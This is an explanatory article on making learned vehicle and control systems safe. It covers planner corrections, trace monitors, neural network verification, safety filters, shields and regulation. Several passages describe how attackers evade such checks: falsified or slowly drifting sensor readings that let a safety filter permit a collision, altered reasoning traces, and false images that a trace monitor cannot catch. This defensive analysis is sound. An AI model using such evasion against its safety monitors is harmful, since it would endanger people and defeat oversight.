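Engineers can also give a safety decision direct control over the planner. Cercola and colleagues tested this without retraining Alpamayo 1.5. While the second network refines its random numbers into a path, each step adds a correction:

new path = old path + the network's own step − *η* · ∇*E*.

The penalty *E* grows when the path goes beyond a safe stopping point, the gradient ∇*E* shows how to change the path to reduce *E*, and *η* sets the strength of the correction. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was 8 m away. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The correction added 3.8 milliseconds to a planning step of 2.3 seconds.

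The closed-loop result shows that the network can brake, but the team supplied the obstacle's position and kept the correction on throughout. A car would need a way to determine when to apply it. When the team used detectors to estimate the obstacle's presence and distance from the network's representation of the images, the share of plans that ran into obstacles at new simulated locations fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the same detectors failed in a simulator that rendered images differently. Even after retraining there, they did not reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle from one moving ahead of the car.

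The planner could be required to slow down whenever the reasoning trace contains a decision to do so. In a separate test, 55% of hazards were recognised using the trace alone, 71% using a visual detector alone, and 87% using both. The rate of false stops in normal scenes rose from 11% with the visual detector alone to 18% with both. Compared with a better visual detector, the trace increased hazard recognition by less than one percentage point and false alarms by almost 17 points.

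In *ReasonBreak*, many changed traces did little harm because the path didn't follow them. Binding the path to the trace would let the same changes affect the car's movement. A designer can limit this risk by letting the trace trigger only more cautious actions. In the test by Cercola and colleagues, it could trigger braking but not acceleration or a turn. An attacker could still use the trace to cause needless braking.

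A car with false observations would be unsafe even if its trace and path agreed perfectly. The trace, like a feature attribution, comes from the same observations as the output it explains. If false images show an empty road, the trace and path both have the car drive on, the monitor detects no inconsistency, and a binding decision would keep the car on its course.

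## What does a formal guarantee leave open?

Stated reasons and feature scores describe single outputs, and tests cover only the cases someone tried. In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep cars in a convoy at a safe distance, against a second network that learned to make the lead car drive as awkwardly as possible. They simulated 10,000 runs in each of four scenarios, and all stayed safe, but they claimed no worst-case guarantee. If the runs are a random sample, 10,000 successes show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 would fail. That bound doesn't apply to runs chosen by an attacker.

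A formal guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input and state within stated assumptions, whereas testing checks only a sample of them. Engineers can prove a property of the network alone, of the network together with the physical system it controls, or of a safety filter that checks each action before the actuators carry it out.

### Proving what a network outputs

Network verification tries to prove that a network's output is acceptable for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron is linear and easy to analyse in each case, but a network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth in combinations as the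 main limit on exact methods.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues reduced the problem in *Reluplex* (2017) by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the proof required it. Their solver handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs.

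Current tools mostly calculate bounds instead of going through cases. Take *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so a tool that bounds them separately gets *f* ≤ 2, although the true maximum is 1. A better tool bounds each term by a straight line:

max(0, *x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and max(0, −*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2.

When the tool adds the lines, *x* cancels and the bound is exactly 1. In larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose. The tool then splits the region or a neuron into two parts and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound.

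*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which ran on one server with a graphics processor. A property is refuted when the tool finds a counterexample.

| Problem | Network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
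| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image networks trained to be verifiable | Seven layers | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When Katz et al. first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. A quarter of the properties were false, so the tools were useful for finding faults as well as ruling them out.

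The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although they are tiny compared with VGG16. These networks use weights and activations of only +1 and −1, which makes them hard to bound, and the allowed changes to the image were often large enough for counterexamples to exist. The problem sets also aren't a random sample of networks in use, because the teams proposed them and voted on which to score.

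The size of the region also affects accuracy. One network trained to be verifiable classified 84% of small colour photographs correctly, and for 66% the classification was proven to stay correct when each colour value could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57% correctly, with 35% proven to stay correct under those larger changes.

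Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use the term open-loop verification for proving that every input in a given set produces an output in a specified set. A collision-avoidance network may give the specified advice for every position in a region, and a sequence of that advice may still lead the aircraft into danger.

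### Following the plant through time

Closed-loop verification includes the plant. As *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, the specification then concerns the states of a plant model. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the plant's motion as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + (*F*(*x*ₖ) + *B* · *u*(*x*ₖ) + *e*ₖ) · *δ*.

*F* is the plant's own motion, *u* is the learned controller, *B* describes the effect of its actions, *e*ₖ is a disturbance from a known set, and *δ* is the length of a time step. The tool starts with a set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach after each step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the plant is safe for the steps calculated. The sets are usually somewhat too large, so an overlap with the unsafe region may be a real danger or only a result of the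 overestimate.

Looseness in the bounds builds up quickly. Suppose a state *x* starts between −1 and 1 and changes by *u* = −0.5*x* at each step, so its true range halves each time. A tool that treats *u* as independent of *x* adds the range of *u* to the range of *x*, so its computed range grows by half at each step. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

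Akinwande and colleagues address this by analyzing the controller and the plant in one calculation that tracks such dependencies over several steps. They replace the nonlinear parts of the plant with linear bounds, and split states and neurons where the bounds are too loose. They report large improvements over earlier tools, but still call scalability "the central obstacle". They tested the method on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition with a category for neural network control systems. One of the largest problems was an aircraft model with 12 state variables. A controller that steers a car by camera takes millions of input values, and a proof about it would also need a model of how each position on the road produces an image.

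Their equation is also limited to controllers that receive the true state *x*ₖ, whereas in an observation attack the controller receives a false one. The proof still applies if the resulting change in the action, multiplied by *B*, stays within the set allowed for *e*ₖ. Otherwise the model has to include the false reading as a separate uncertainty with its own limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that act on an uncertain state.

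### Checking each action with a safety filter

A safety filter avoids the need to verify a large network. It replaces any unsafe action that the learned controller proposes with the nearest safe one. Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, describe this as choosing among all actions that keep the next state in a safe set. The learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the proof concerns only the filter and the plant.

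Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At every step, the filter allows only actions for which

*h*(*x*ₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − *β*) · *h*(*x*ₖ),

with *β* between 0 and 1. If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The value of *β* determines how quickly the plant may approach the limit. At *β* = 0.1, it may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step.

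The proof also requires every state in the safe set to have a permitted action, so the safe set has to be smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the constraint. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 6 m behind a stationary truck, still satisfies a 5 m minimum gap. But braking at 7 m/s², it needs almost 29 m to stop, so the filter has to intervene much earlier.

The condition above uses the true state, which the filter doesn't know. If the estimate *x̂*ₖ is wrong by at most *ε*, the filter can require the condition for every state that could be the true one:

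*h*(*f*(*x*, *u*ₖ)) ≥ (1 − *β*) · *h*(*x*) for every *x* within *ε* of *x̂*ₖ.

Here *f* is the model of the plant. One action has to work for all these states at once, so a larger *ε* leaves fewer actions to choose from, and with enough uncertainty there may be none. If a car has 0.9 m of room on each side within its lane but could be more than 0.9 m from its estimated position, it may already be over either line.

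Running a filter takes little computing power, but finding a suitable *h* and proving that it works is hard. Ladner and colleagues included 12 such proof problems for learned functions, covering nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. They also settled all 80 problems about the stability of a learned controller for a small drone. Those problems use a neural network to model the drone's dynamics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the model is accurate.

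### A gap of 5 metres

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m behind the car ahead, and its filter assumes that the distance sensor is wrong by at most 1 m. A reading of 8 m is then safe, since the true gap is at least 7 m. If an attacker adds 4 m to the reading and there is no other error, the true gap is only 4 m when the sensor reports 8 m. The car is then unsafe, but the proof is still correct, because it guarantees a gap of at least 5 m only if the sensor error is at most 1 m.

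The filter also allows the car to move closer. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the filter controls the closing speed directly, ten times a second, with *h* equal to the gap minus 5 m and *β* = 0.1. In each step the gap may shrink by a tenth of the guaranteed margin, which is

0.1 × (reading − 1 − 5) = 0.1 × (reading − 6).

At a reading of 8 m, the filter lets the car close in by up to 0.2 m per step, or 2 m/s. The permitted speed falls as the reading approaches 6 m, where the car stops closing in. Without an attack, this leaves a true gap of at least 5 m. If an attacker adds 4 m to every reading, the car settles 2 m behind the car in front. If the attacker adds more than 6 m, the filter allows a collision.

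A sudden jump of 4 m would probably set off a detector, but a slow drift might not. Arnström and Teixeira showed in simulation that an attacker can falsify readings so that a safety filter lets a plant leave its safe set without setting off an alarm, even if the attacker starts with no model of the plant.

### Other assumptions an attacker can break

The filter's calculation also depends on the plant model. If the model assumes braking at 7 m/s², the filter calculates that a car closing at 2 m/s needs 0.3 m to match the speed of the car ahead. On ice, with braking at 1 m/s², the car needs 2 m. An attacker can exploit a slippery stretch of road, or alter the brake command after the filter has checked it, so that the car carries out a different action from the safe one the filter chose.

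The constraint may be incomplete. A filter that protects only the gap to the vehicle ahead can approve a steering command that takes the car out of its lane, even though every condition in the proof still holds. Engineers can prove only the properties they have written down, and writing them down is sometimes difficult even when they know what they want. For one power-grid problem set in the competition, the designers had to build the check of the grid's limits into the neural network because the standard format couldn't express sines and cosines. A 2026 version of the format allows more kinds of properties.

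A constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with whole numbers. The surroundings set *x*, and the system then sets *y*. Whenever *x* is below 2, the next *y* must be above 1, and whenever *x* is 2 or more, the current *y* must be below *x*. If *x* is 1 and then 2, the second *y* must be above 1 and below 2. No whole number is, so no filter can satisfy the specification. The paper's method searches for short sequences like this one, so that designers can see which requirements conflict before they rely on the filter.

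Finally, many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in a different order. Researchers have shown that rounding errors can lead a verifier to certify a property that the network violates when it runs.

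The organisers of the verification competition have faced this too. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

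Verifiers have ordinary programming errors too. The competition recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for the winner, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, had none. These counts combine false proofs with badly reported counterexamples, so they can't show how often a claimed proof was wrong. It would be safer if each verifier output its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. The organisers name this as a long-term goal.

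### Wider bounds, independent sensors and backup controllers

The simplest defence is to assume a larger error. To withstand a false shift of 4 m on top of the ordinary error of 1 m, the filter in the gap example must assume an error of 5 m. The car then stops closing in at a reading of 10 m instead of 6 m. If cars are 4.5 m long, each one in a column takes up 14.5 m of road instead of 10.5 m, so 28% fewer fit on the same stretch. An attacker who can add 10 m still defeats the filter. Assuming a larger error is therefore most useful when something else limits the attacker, such as a detector that reliably catches larger shifts.

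A second distance sensor protects the car more efficiently. Suppose both sensors have an ordinary error of at most 1 m, and the filter always uses the smaller reading. If at least one sensor is not compromised, the true gap is no more than 1 m below the smaller reading, whatever the other sensor reports. With readings of 8 m and 4 m, the filter assumes a gap of 3 m and makes the car drop back, without having to identify the false reading. Finding the true gap would take more sensors, as it does in attack-tolerant estimation, but here only an overestimate is dangerous. The method doesn't work for keeping a car in its lane, where errors to either side are dangerous.

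The attacker can still make the car brake needlessly by lowering one reading. The guarantee no longer holds if a single attack reaches both sensors, so the sensors should differ in what they measure and in how their readings reach the filter.

Engineers can also add a simple backup controller that takes over when the plant nears its limit. It may do nothing except brake, so its behaviour is much easier to prove than that of a large network. It has to take over early enough to keep the plant within the limit. In the gap example, a car closing in at 2 m/s moves 0.2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second and 0.3 m while braking at 7 m/s². With a sensor error of 1 m, the backup has to take over at a reading of about 6.5 m, provided the car ahead doesn't brake.

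A backup that uses the same false reading will take over too late or not at all. The backup needs its own sensor, and preferably its own computer and its own connection to the brakes. This separation also has to withstand an attack, since the Triton malware targeted this kind of safety controller. For some controlled systems, such as a patient who depends on an insulin pump, the backup has no simple safe action to take.

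Without a reliable model of the plant, a defence has to rely on tests. Purdue University's *RAA-LEC* project built a safety filter, or shield, against falsified states while treating both the controller and its surroundings as unknown. The team reports that it was effective in experiments with F-16 navigation and humanoid robot movement. These results are evidence about the attacks the team tried, not a guarantee.

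### Explaining why a shield blocked an action

An operator may want to know why a shield overruled the controller, but a shield for reinforcement learning is often a large table of the actions permitted in every state, which is hard to read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) derive explanations from the same calculation that produces the shield.

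One method of shielding a learned controller starts with a model of its surroundings and a safety specification. For each state and action, the method calculates the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The resulting shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky one. A threshold above zero therefore gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities.

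The explanation comes in up to three parts. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, first classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. Another tree shows which actions the shield permits in that situation. For a blocked action, the operator can also see the most likely ways it would lead to a violation. In one example, the shield stops a robot on a frozen lake from moving north because the robot would then have an 8% probability of falling into a hole, which is above the 7.5% threshold.

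The largest shield in the tests controlled a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. It had 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds to calculate on a laptop. As a single tree, it had 555 nodes. When it was split into two levels, the first-level tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged about 45. In the simplest motorway scenario, a single tree needed only seven nodes, so the first-level tree was no smaller. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is by its number of nodes, and plan a study with users.

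The classification matches the calculated risk in every state of the model, so these explanations, unlike some reasoning traces, describe what determined the decision. But they explain only why the shield allowed or blocked an action, not why the learned controller proposed it. They also depend on the reading. In another of the paper's examples, an obstacle is 4 m away and the shield permits only braking, because the distance is less than 5 m. If an attacker added 4 m to the reading, the same tree would give the explanation that the car may keep its speed because the obstacle is more than 5 m away. The car would then hit the obstacle, even though the explanation correctly described the shield's decision.

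### What regulators require

The main rules for vehicles and medical devices require or recommend tests and a documented process for finding and reducing risks, but none requires a formal proof.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system has to withstand. Other articles require testing, risk management and technical documentation.

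These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

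Under the Act as adopted in 2024, those products include medical devices that need an independent assessment, such as an automated insulin system. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulating them through medical device law. Cars are already treated this way. Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicle approval.

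For cars, UN Regulation 155 has more immediate force. Manufacturers in countries that apply it, including the EU states, need a certified system for managing cybersecurity and approval for each vehicle type. They must assess the risks, show how they have reduced them, and test whether the measures work. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers messages, software and connections, so whether a manufacturer considers a misleading roadside poster depends largely on its own risk assessment.

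ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who choose to follow it give a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the AI's errors don't create an unreasonable risk. That evidence can include formal proofs and tests. The document addresses unsafe behaviour caused by errors and weaknesses in the AI, while deliberate attacks are covered mainly by ISO/SAE 21434.

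In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance revised in 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a threat model, a risk assessment and security tests, including attempts to break into the device. Draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI mentions poisoned data and inputs designed to evade a model. Guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from it has to convince the FDA in another way.

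| Rule | Status | Formal proof | Testing | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Required | Required |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Not required | Required | Required, with a certificate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Possible as evidence | Expected as evidence | Central requirement |
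| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations, backed by a law | Not requested | Recommended | Recommended, partly required by law |

A manufacturer that submits a proof still has to show that the proof's assumptions hold on the road or in the patient. For the car in the gap example, the manufacturer needs evidence that the distance error stays below 1 m even when someone is trying to increase it.
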